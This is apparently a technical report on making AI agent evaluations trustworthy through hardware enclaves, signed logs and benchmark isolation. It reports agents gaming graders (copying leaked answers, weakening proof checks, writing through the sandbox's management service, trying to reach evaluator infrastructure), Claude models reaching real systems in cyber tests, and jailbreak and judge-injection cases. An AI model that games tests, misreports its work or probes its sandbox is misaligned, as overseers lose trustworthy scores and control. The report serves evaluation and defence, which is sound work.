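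The settings file cannot guarantee how fast the machine runs, because the host controls how much processor time an enclave receives. A developer that hosts its own evaluation could choose faster processors so its agent gets more done in an hour than a competitor's. Limiting actions instead of minutes removes much of this advantage. The harness can also run a short speed test before each task and include the result in the signed record.

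Infrastructure problems can also prevent some of a benchmark's tasks from running. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure challenges. A model that solves 334 tasks scores 70.0 percent out of 477 but 66.8 percent out of 500. The signed statement should therefore list every task that did not run.

Fixing all these settings does not make the score repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its top-ranked token.

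### Desktops inside virtual machines

Tests of computer use, in which the agent reads a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard, commonly run in a full virtual machine with its own operating system. The enclaves large enough for this are themselves virtual machines, so the desktop runs as a virtual machine inside another one, an arrangement called nested virtualisation. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* distinguishes three layers: Amazon's physical machine, the customer's virtual machine, and the virtual machines the customer creates inside it. For an attested desktop test, the middle layer has to be confidential.

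The large cloud companies mostly do not offer this combination. AWS allows nesting only on certain Intel-based machines, but offers AMD's confidential technology, SEV-SNP, on the AMD-based M6a, C6a and R6a series. Microsoft lists nesting as unsupported on its Intel-based confidential series, DCesv6. Google Cloud excludes AMD-based machines from nesting except for the N4D series, which its *Supported configurations* does not list as confidential. Google's list of exclusions does not mention its Intel-based confidential machines, so an evaluator would have to test whether nesting works on them.

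The chips are less of an obstacle. AMD's processors divide a confidential machine into four privilege levels, and Omega uses these levels to separate agents from their log. According to *SoK*, a small hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) can run at the most privileged level, which makes secure nesting possible. An evaluator with its own server could build on this design.

A simpler solution is to give the desktop its own confidential machine beside the one that holds the harness. Microsoft's *DCas_cc_v5 and DCads_cc_v5-series (Preview)* describes a series in which a customer's virtual machine can start confidential ones, although the series was only in preview in 2024. Renting two ordinary confidential machines has the same effect. If the test needs only a Linux desktop, a container may be enough.

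Where nesting is available, it slows the desktop. Google Cloud warns of a performance loss of 10 percent or more for work that depends on the processor, and possibly more for work that reads and writes a lot of data. A slow desktop can make an agent exceed a time limit, so evaluators should compare scores only between runs that use the same setup.

### Networks of machines

Cybersecurity tests often use a *cyber range*, a network of deliberately vulnerable machines that the agent has to break into. An evaluator can measure every machine before the test begins, but once the agent takes over a target, that target may run any code the agent chooses. The rules that keep traffic inside the range therefore have to operate somewhere the agent cannot reach from a compromised target.

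A mistake in those rules can let a model reach systems outside the test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The tests ran in environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines the model accessed were connected to the internet, and neither company noticed. In one scenario, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website.

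Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 runs, but its search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth case, from January, with the same misconfiguration. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The relevant failure for attestation is the misconfiguration, though Anthropic also examined how the models behaved.

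A measured environment would have given both companies a fixed record of the network rules to compare with the prompt. It would not have prevented the mistake automatically, because a wrong configuration also produces a valid hash. The record would have had to include every machine in the range, because the open connections were on machines that the model accessed during the test. A measurement of only the agent's own container could have looked correct.

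Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets new rules for its partners, under which a cyber evaluation has no internet access by default and the environment's only outside connection is to the model's interface. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say it has no access, because a misconfiguration could make that statement false. In an attested run, a measured program can verify the isolation by trying to reach outside addresses from every machine and adding the results to the signed log. If the model also runs inside the boundary, the environment needs no outside connection.

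### Joining several enclaves

When the model, the harness and the environment run in separate enclaves, the evaluator has to show that they were connected only to each other. The enclaves can check one another's hardware reports and use the keys in them to encrypt their traffic, much as the provider and the auditor do before uploading files in Schnabl and colleagues' scheme. The final statement includes all the reports, so a reader can verify that the observations came from the measured desktop or range.

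Earlier audit projects built a custom protocol for each case and had to re-establish the chain of trust whenever the parties or files changed. *Cove*, a framework from 2026, instead provides reusable building blocks for multi-stage audits among parties who distrust one another. It can express confidential benchmarks, inference from a model with attested capabilities, and two-sided verification of capabilities. The project has demonstrated a confidential benchmark from start to finish on TDX. It uses dstack, which lets confidential containers move between different makers' enclaves, according to *Dstack* (2025). An agent's environment could be another stage with its own measurement.

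An attestation should cover how the components are connected as well as which components are present. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticizes Cocos AI, a platform whose manifest names the datasets and algorithms in a computation, for not specifying how data may move between them. In an evaluation, such a manifest could correctly list the model, the environment and the answer key even if the agent could read the answer key from its container.

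*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MICA, an extension to the firmware of Arm's confidential computing architecture. The owner of each enclave writes a policy that lists its permitted channels to other enclaves and to the host. A policy can also restrict what those other enclaves may communicate with. The firmware admits an enclave to the group only if the policies are compatible, and a group attestation then covers all the members and their channels. This took 246 milliseconds for two enclaves and 598 for three. Uploading a policy first took about 1.5 seconds.

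MICA suits a cyber range because the firmware that enforces the channels runs outside the machines the agent attacks, so even an agent with full control of a target could not open a new connection to the host. The prototype requires all the enclaves to be on one physical machine, and it does not block timing leaks.

*Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a faster way to connect enclaves when a range is spread over several servers. The system starts a cluster of 100 nodes in under 1.5 seconds and slows distributed computations by 6.1 percent compared with unencrypted connections. But it enforces its rules in the kernel of each protected machine. An agent that gained full control of a target's kernel could probably switch off the rules there, so the evaluator would need to put the targets behind a separate gateway.

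Some environments contain code that their owner wants to keep secret, such as a commercial cyber range or a developer's own search engine. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes two enclaves for such cases, one that builds the program from its secret source code and one that runs agreed audit tools on the same source. A verifier learns the audit results and the program's hash, and can check that the running program was built from the source the tools examined. The tools could look for outside network connections or special treatment of test questions. The value of a clean result depends on the tools, which the scheme takes as given. Everyone must also be able to check the two enclaves' measurements, or trust would shift to whoever supplies them.

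### Frozen copies of the web

A frozen copy of the web prevents the attack in which a developer edits a wiki page during a run. For the question about the town library's roof, the evaluator would copy the council's website, the local history wiki and many other pages before the developer could learn the question. The evaluator would then build a search index over the copy and measure the pages, the index and the search program.

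A large copy does not slow the start of a run much, because a Merkle tree lets the machine check each page only when the agent opens it. A one-terabyte copy contains about 244 million 4-kilobyte blocks. A block can hold 128 hashes of 32 bytes each, so four levels of hashes connect any block to the root. A fixed collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or a set of court decisions, works the same way and is easier to make complete.

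The choice of pages affects how difficult the task is. If the copy contains only fifty pages about the town, almost any search will find the right one, so the evaluator has to include the misleading and irrelevant pages that a real search would return. The copy also has no responses to requests that nobody made while collecting it, so flight searches, online forms and personal accounts need a simulated service.

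Questions that rely on live web pages go stale when a page disappears or the correct answer changes, and the grader may then reject an answer that is right. A frozen copy of the pages keeps the question and answer matched, but models trained later may have read the same pages and may answer from memory without searching. The evaluator can detect some of this by first asking the questions without the search tool.

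### Users and tools played by a model

A second language model can stand in for a customer, a colleague or a service that the evaluator cannot copy. Anthropic, for example, ran cybersecurity simulations in which another language model produced the result of every tool call. The evaluator can hash this simulator's weights, prompt and sampling settings. An auditor can then check its answers as they would the agent's, by replaying them or asking for a proof. If the simulator is a commercial model on someone else's servers, readers have to trust that provider instead.

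A simulator can be hashed and still imitate the real environment badly. A simulated computer may list a file and then report, ten steps later, that no such file exists. A simulated customer may volunteer an account number that a real customer would have to look up. Replacing the simulator can therefore change the score, just as replacing the harness can, so the evaluator should choose the simulator and publish its identity with the result.

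### Faulty tools with valid hashes

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* audits 34 tools that change data, drawn from four published benchmarks, by comparing each tool's behavior with its description. The researchers confirmed that seven tools were faulty and that the MedAgentBench grader gives credit for changes to medical records without reading the records. The maintainers of MedAgentBench had deliberately left out the step that writes to the record, but the tool still returns a success message to the agent. According to the paper, the benchmark's published success rates for these tasks, up to 71.33 percent, come from runs in which no record changed.

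Another fault is in tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. One tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but someone had disabled the program's check for this. When the researchers called the tool for a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes, created a draft bill for $80 and returned a success message. They constructed 1,120 runs in which the line is suspended, receives data and is reactivated. The grader gave full credit to every run with the faulty tool and to none with the repaired tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, so the experiment does not show that any published score is wrong.

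Attestation would certify such a faulty tool, and the fault would recur in every rerun from the same image. Faulty tasks are a similar problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The evaluator therefore has to test the tools and tasks before publishing their hashes, and automatic checks are not enough. The audit's own checker missed 33 of the faults that the researchers planted in real tools, 29 of them because no test call revealed the fault. Measurement helps after a repair because the repaired tool has a different hash, so old scores can't be mistaken for new ones.

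### The cost in realism

An enclosed test can measure something different from the work people want the agent to do. Programmers look up existing fixes all the time, and an agent that finds one saves its user effort. Cursor's sealed scores are a better guide to how well the models repair unfamiliar bugs, but its open scores may be a better guide to how useful they are on popular software. The evaluator has to decide which ability the score should measure before setting the network rules.

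Enclosure is a greater problem for tests of how a model behaves, because a model may act differently if it recognises the setting as artificial. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation and ran two newer models in it. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Features of a measured environment, such as a fixed date, dead links and a missing network, could also lead a model to recognise that the setting is artificial. Opening the network connection would remove some of these clues but bring back the risk to real systems. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against that risk.

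An evaluator can estimate how much enclosing the environment changes the results by running some of the tasks again on live services, with a notary certifying the pages. This works only for tasks that are safe to run outside, and small samples will miss moderate differences. If the agent succeeds about half the time and the outcomes are independent, an evaluator who runs 100 tasks in each setting can reliably tell a gap in success rates from chance only if it is about 14 percentage points or more.

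## Keeping the agent from altering its own score

Putting the environment inside an enclave stops the developer from tampering with a run, but it also puts the agent close to the program that grades it. In the calendar repair, the harness copied the agent's source file into a fresh container before running the hidden tests. If it had run them in the agent's own container, a file the agent wrote there could have changed how the test program reports its results, making every test appear to pass. The score would then have been meaningless, but the enclave would still have signed the record as accurate, because the model did take those actions and the measured grader did award the point.

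Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without doing the intended task. This is hardly a problem in fixed-prompt tests, because the model usually just returns text for the grader to read. NIST considers it particularly acute for agents, which can often run code and use the internet. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, distinguish two forms: solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the scoring.

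Such gaps are common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a coding agent that searches benchmarks for them. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. BenchJack could use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. Its scores show how well a model could do by exploiting the flaws, though models usually attempt less.

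### How often agents cheat

Estimates of how often agents cheat vary widely. Hamin and Edelman searched old logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found successful cheating in 0.1 to 4.8 percent of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. They treat these figures as lower bounds. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent.

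The UK's AI Security Institute counted attempts to cheat as well as successes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1 percent. The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic may be far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in Cawley's (2026) *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

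Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

### Conditions for a trustworthy score

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues describe a system that checks whether an agent earned its score by permitted means. They divide an evaluation into six phases: setup, the agent's work, the handoff of its submission, grading, collection of the score, and release of the results and logs. The score is trustworthy if seven conditions hold across these phases. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented example of each condition being violated in the calendar repair.

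| Condition | Requirement | Possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | The agent cannot see protected material | The agent can read the hidden tests |
| 2. Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent can change the test program |
| 3. Handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader | An undeclared settings file travels with the source file |
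| 4. Reward provenance | The score comes from the grader's own output | The harness reads the score from a file the agent can write |
| 5. Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as a pass | The tests crash and the harness records no failures |
| 6. Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers do not give a later run protected information | The next agent finds the previous agent's solution |
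| 7. Semantic adequacy | A pass means what the benchmark intends | The tests check only 2024, and the agent adds a special case for that year |

The first six conditions are structural, so records of files, processes and permissions can show whether they held. Semantic adequacy requires judgement, and BenchShield records it as a question for review. This condition can fail even when nobody cheats. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

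Leftovers from earlier runs can change an agent's behaviour as well as reveal answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. When they moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose earlier record had been empty.

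Zheng and colleagues also wrote the structural conditions as a formal model and checked it by computer. The check confirmed that safe configurations never reach a violation and that an honest agent can still finish. This result applies only to the model, so each run still needs evidence that the real containers and permissions behave as they do in the model.

### Checking the task and the run

BenchShield examines a task before any agent attempts it:

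1. Software reads the task's files and the sandbox settings, and drafts a *task binding*. This document states who controls each file or service and what the agent may submit. The benchmark's author fills in whatever the software cannot infer.
2. The software draws a graph of which components can read, change or run which others. It then traces four kinds of influence through the graph: the agent's control, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs. Any route to a forbidden place is a possible exploit.
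3. Language models read the files for facts that the software misses, such as an answer inside a setup file. They can add connections to the graph but cannot delete any.

During the run, probes in the evaluation software record each event that could affect the score, such as the agent gaining access to a protected file or the harness reading the score. The checker applies the six structural conditions as the events arrive. Separate language models answer questions about meaning, and each receives only the evidence for its own question. They can flag a run but cannot alter the recorded events. BenchShield then seals the evidence in a bundle, and anyone who has it can repeat the structural check without rerunning the agent.

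BenchShield reports one of four verdicts, separately from whether the agent passed the task:

- **Checked**: the run met the conditions, and the required evidence is complete.
- **VectorExposed**: the task contains a possible exploit, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation**: the evidence shows that the agent used a forbidden route or tried to.
- **Inconclusive**: evidence is missing or contradictory, or BenchShield does not support the set-up.

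The distinction between an exposed route and a used one allows an evaluator to keep honest runs on a flawed task.

### What isolation can fix

Two passing runs on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 3 show that isolating the grader is sometimes not enough. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The grader ran in its own environment but rebuilt the project from source files the agent was allowed to submit. Those files contained a setting that weakened the proof check, so an invalid proof received full marks.

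A stricter boundary, where the evaluator controls the checker's settings and accepts only the text of the proof, would fix this. Zheng and colleagues advise against just banning the setting the agent used, because that would treat only one symptom.

In the other run, the agent had to work out which of a telecom company's billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the answers in the benchmark's public repository, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. The agent submitted a permitted file with the correct contents, and nothing in the file showed how the agent had produced it. Another agent got the same score on this task by analysing the records.

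The task allowed internet access, so someone had to judge whether the downloaded files were legitimate sources or leaked answers. Blocking the network would have prevented this shortcut, but a test of web research needs network access. A page that is legitimate evidence for one question may also contain the leaked answer to another.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much each common form of isolation would have helped on 178 task packages with known exploits. For each of the first four conditions, grading in a separate environment would have removed the exploit routes in 82 to 95 percent of the affected packages. Running the agent without administrator rights would have removed roughly half of the problems with observation and authority. Blocking the network would have removed only 2 percent, because most exploits in this collection were local. Scores fell much more when Cursor sealed the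 version history and restricted internet access, which suggests that the 2 percent figure may not hold for other benchmarks. No form of isolation would have helped with failure handling or semantic adequacy, which depend on how the grader interprets a result.

Adding separation later is difficult. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. The original exploits mostly stopped working, but the patch cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of patching brought that share below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on two of them. The benchmarks that stayed vulnerable had riskier designs, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

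Patching a grader can also make it reject legitimate solutions. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an automated repair loop that checks whether such solutions still pass after each repair. The paper treats answers leaked by whoever submits the agent as a separate threat.

An agent can also get past a boundary through software outside the task. In one run on the benchmark SkillsBench, an agent wrote to a forbidden directory through the sandbox's own management service. This service does not appear in any task file, so checking the task files could not have revealed the route. The grader rejected the result, but BenchShield still counts the attempt as a violation. In an attested run, the measured boundary therefore has to include the sandbox software as well as the task image.

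### How well BenchShield works

Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 456 runs that they selected from more than 31,000 public ones and labelled by hand. Reward hacking occurs in 314 of the 456 runs (69 percent). This percentage is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because some of the exploits were deliberately elicited.

The pre-run check had to use only the task files to find every condition that a known exploit broke. The table gives the share of exploits for which it succeeded, with BenchJack for comparison.

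| Benchmark | BenchShield, five attempts combined | BenchShield, average attempt | BenchJack, five attempts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 77% | 66% | 23% |
| SkillsBench | 88% | 73% | 25% |
| ClawsBench | 100% | 95% | 94% |

The headline range of 77 to 100 percent therefore requires five attempts per task. Even then, BenchShield identified the specific channel an agent used in only 43 to 78 percent of cases. The comparison somewhat disadvantages BenchJack, because Zheng and colleagues turned off its exploit generation and translated its findings into their own categories.

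The evidence collected during runs was tested on 144 runs of known type. BenchShield gave 126 of them a verdict other than Inconclusive, and 121 of those verdicts were correct, which gives the reported accuracy of 96 percent. If Inconclusive counts as a miss, accuracy is 84 percent. No exploit received the verdict Checked, but three honest runs received AgentViolation. The conditions were also easier than in practice, because the exploits were replays of recorded runs, and the honest runs either executed the reference solution or came from agents with guidance based on it.

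A language model that read only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. It missed 65 percent of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs. This test used a different sample of 40 runs, so the gap between 36 and 96 percent only roughly measures how much the additional evidence helps.

A transcript can show that an agent tried to change a file, but not whether the grader later read that file. Checking only the start and end of a run would not help either, because agents typically first tried an exploit 60 percent of the way through.

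The structural check takes under two minutes and needs no language model. The full audit costs $5 to $10 per run.

### What cheating does to the score

An exploit doesn't always change the result. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a score misleading only if the benchmark made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the outcome. They make an exception for graders that award undeserved credit by themselves, as on one benchmark where an empty submission received full marks.

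They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. Several groups had no confirmed problems, while on Frontier Science, 67 percent of the passing runs did, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Some of the other groups contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't apply to whole benchmarks. Where a fair comparison existed, Shao and colleagues measured the inflation as

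G = score with the shortcut − score without it.

In five such cases, *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The evaluator also has to decide how to count runs in which the agent cheated. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

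Attesting every run would not have ruled out any of the three estimates. The evaluator should therefore include the counting rule in the committed grader, so that nobody can choose it after seeing the results.

### Running the recorder in an enclave

BenchShield trusts the machine that runs the evaluation, so a developer who owns that machine could delete the record of a violation before BenchShield seals the bundle, and the check could then return Checked. Running the recorder in an enclave should prevent this, but that is an inference from how the two technologies work, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it.

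The enclave would load the grader and BenchShield's recorder and checker before the run begins. At the end, it would sign the score, the verdict, and hashes of the task binding, transcript and evidence bundle.

The software that runs the containers would also have to be inside the enclave. Otherwise, the recorder would depend on the developer's machine for information about files and permissions, and would sign whatever that machine reported.

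BenchShield would also need a different way to monitor the agent's actions. At present, the harness (the program that drives the agent) runs inside the agent's container and reports each tool call. An agent that took control of the harness might be able to falsify these reports. The harness should instead run outside the container and carry out each tool call itself, at a privilege level the agent cannot reach. Omega keeps its log at such a level.

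The enclave would protect the recorder from the machine's operator, but only ordinary software boundaries would protect it from the agent. Agents do test such boundaries. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

Readers would have to trust BenchShield's code as well as the chip maker. The instrumentation alone is 34,000 lines long, and an error in it could put a valid signature on a wrong verdict.

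### Graders that are themselves models

No simple program can grade a research report or a conversation with a customer, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. They also use models to look for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes reviewer models that score transcripts against a list of known risks for each benchmark.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) defines a judge as one model combined with one prompt, so changing the grading instructions creates a different judge. An attestation can identify the judge by its weights, prompt and sampling settings, as it does a simulated user, and should also cover the exact material the judge received. It then establishes that this judge gave this verdict, although if the judge runs on a commercial provider's servers, relying on the attestation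 again requires trusting that provider.

The attestation cannot establish that the judge's verdict is correct, so the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rate by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Shao and colleagues did this for the judge in their audit, using 53 runs on Frontier Science, three of which fell outside the comparison. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied a solution and 2 of the 12 honest runs, so 94 percent of its flags were correct.

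That figure would be much lower on a benchmark where copying is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passing runs are copies and the judge makes errors at the same rates. It would flag about 38 of the copies and 158 of the 950 honest runs, so only 19 percent of the runs it flagged would be copies. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain because it comes from only 12 runs. An evaluator should measure a judge's errors on runs similar to those it will grade, and have people review each flag before it affects a score.

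The agent can also try to influence the judge, since its submission may contain text that the judge treats as instructions. Wang and colleagues list this as one of eight classes of benchmark flaw. BenchShield limits the damage by giving each judge model a narrow question and keeping the structural record out of its reach. If the agent manipulates a judge model's answer, the evaluation could still miss a violation that only a judgement about meaning would reveal.

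An evaluator can measure how readily a model cheats without using judges. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to flag any run that takes one. The software can detect only the planted shortcuts, so an unflagged run may still involve other kinds of cheating.

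## Attesting red-teaming by human testers

Developers and governments use *red-teaming*, in which people search a system for weaknesses, to look for failures that nobody planted or predicted. Testers may try to talk a model past its safeguards (a *jailbreak*) or hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read (a *prompt injection*). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a key advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks is that red teams can adapt their tests to the system they are testing.

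An enclave measures software by hashing a file, which it cannot do with a human tester. An auditor also cannot replay the tester's half of a conversation, because a tester shown the same replies again would already know how the conversation ended, and might respond differently even without that knowledge. The auditor can still replay the model's half by treating the tester's messages like recorded web pages. The evidence can therefore cover what the tester typed and what the model answered, but not how the tester came to write those messages.

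### What the record has to identify

Red-teaming can last for weeks, and the system may change in that time. After CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Attempts before and after such a fix test different systems. Replies within one conversation may also come from different models. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Each reply therefore has to be labeled with the model that wrote it and the safeguards in force.

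The record must also state what access the testers had. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers also received internal documents and live scores from the classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful exchanges. They could develop an attack on an unprotected version and refine it against stronger defences. If a team with this access breaks a model in five hours, an outsider without it would probably need longer.

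Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without the instructions. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the testers ranged from crowdworkers to security professionals. Some instructions defined what counts as harm, and others left it to the tester.

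### Signing each turn

An evaluator could combine enclaves, signatures and an outside log in the following protocol.

1. An accreditation body checks the tester's identity and signs a certificate for the tester's public key. The matching secret key stays in a hardware token.
2. The evaluator and the developer sign a session statement. It contains the hashes of the model, safeguards and tools, the tester's instructions, the access granted, the time limit and the definition of a serious failure.
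3. The tester writes a message. The tester's software adds the session number, the turn number and the hash of the previous turn, and the token signs the whole.
4. The endpoint, which is the program that receives messages for the model, runs in an enclave. It checks the tester's signature, removes it, and passes only the message to the safeguards and the model. It then signs the reply together with the hash of the message, the name of the model that answered and anything the safeguards did. It signs refusals and blocked messages as well.
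5. Both sides send the hash of the turn to a log that neither controls. The log adds the time, and the next turn begins only after the log confirms the entry.
6. At the end, the tester signs a list of findings and the number of sessions. The endpoint signs its own count of the sessions it opened for that key.

The endpoint removes the signature in step 4 because a developer that could recognise testers' messages might apply stricter safeguards to them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that Volkswagen built cars whose software detected emissions tests. They point out that an AI developer would not need a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. With a measured endpoint, the developer could not switch systems without changing the hashes in the replies.

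| Record | Dispute it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the tester's key | Whether the key belonged to an accredited tester | Whether someone else was typing |
| Tester's signature on a message | Whether this key sent exactly these words | Who thought of them |
| Endpoint's signature on a reply | Whether the system gave this answer | Whether the answer is harmful |
| Model and safeguard hashes in each reply | Whether the developer changed the system during the test | Whether customers get the same system |
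| Outside log | When each turn took place, and whether anyone deleted failed attempts | Attempts on other accounts or models |
| Tester's closing statement | Whether the tester had reported a finding by that date | Findings the tester kept back |

Two disputes over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 show where such signatures would help. Shortly after the release, a researcher published the supposed results of a jailbreak. As Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the genuine ones contained only general information from public sources. Signed replies would have settled whether Fable 5 had produced each output, though not whether the genuine ones were dangerous.

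The US government also restricted the model on 12 June over a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic complained it had received only verbal evidence. A signed transcript would at least have given both sides the same conversation to examine.

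If the developer holds the endpoint's key, the signature prevents the developer from later denying a reply, which would have been enough in the dispute with the researcher. But the developer could still sign a refusal that an employee wrote. Showing that the named model wrote the reply requires either a key that exists only inside the measured enclave or an auditor who replays the transcript.

### Skill, effort and undisclosed help

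The results of red-teaming depend heavily on the tester's skill, which no signature can show. Two public competitions, both hosted by the company Gray Swan with support from AISI and several developers, give an idea of how much skill matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger one, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the other.

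| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the 2025 spring competition, the top five participants each broke 924 combinations of model and scenario, and the tenth broke 835, according to Gray Swan's leaderboard. Those ten people accounted for about 14 percent of all successes but made up roughly 0.5 percent of the participants. An exercise that recruited none of them would have found less. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of their success came from skill and how much from the hours they put in. A signed log has the same weakness, because an hour's gap between two messages may be work or a break.

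Testers can also get help that the logs don't record. They may practise on another model, ask a colleague, or have a language model write the attack, and then type the finished version into the signed session. The record would show one attempt and one success, and any estimate based on it of how long the safeguards held would be badly wrong. Dziemian and colleagues note that participants could learn a strategy on one model and adapt it for others.

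A tester may withhold a finding, for instance to use it in a later competition with a larger prize. A full transcript helps a little, because an evaluator can grade the attempts that the tester did not submit, but it will not include attacks that the tester never typed. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total. Successes made up 12.8 percent of submissions but only 3.2 percent of all attempts, so a report that omits unsubmitted attempts can make the success rate look four times as high.

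Testers' independence depends on money and contracts. Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the terms can back out. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer. The session statement can include a declaration of payments and other interests, and the signature makes it easier to hold someone responsible if the declaration is false.

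### "Testers found no serious failure"

Suppose a developer reports that testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, if none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1 percent. Even at that rate, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

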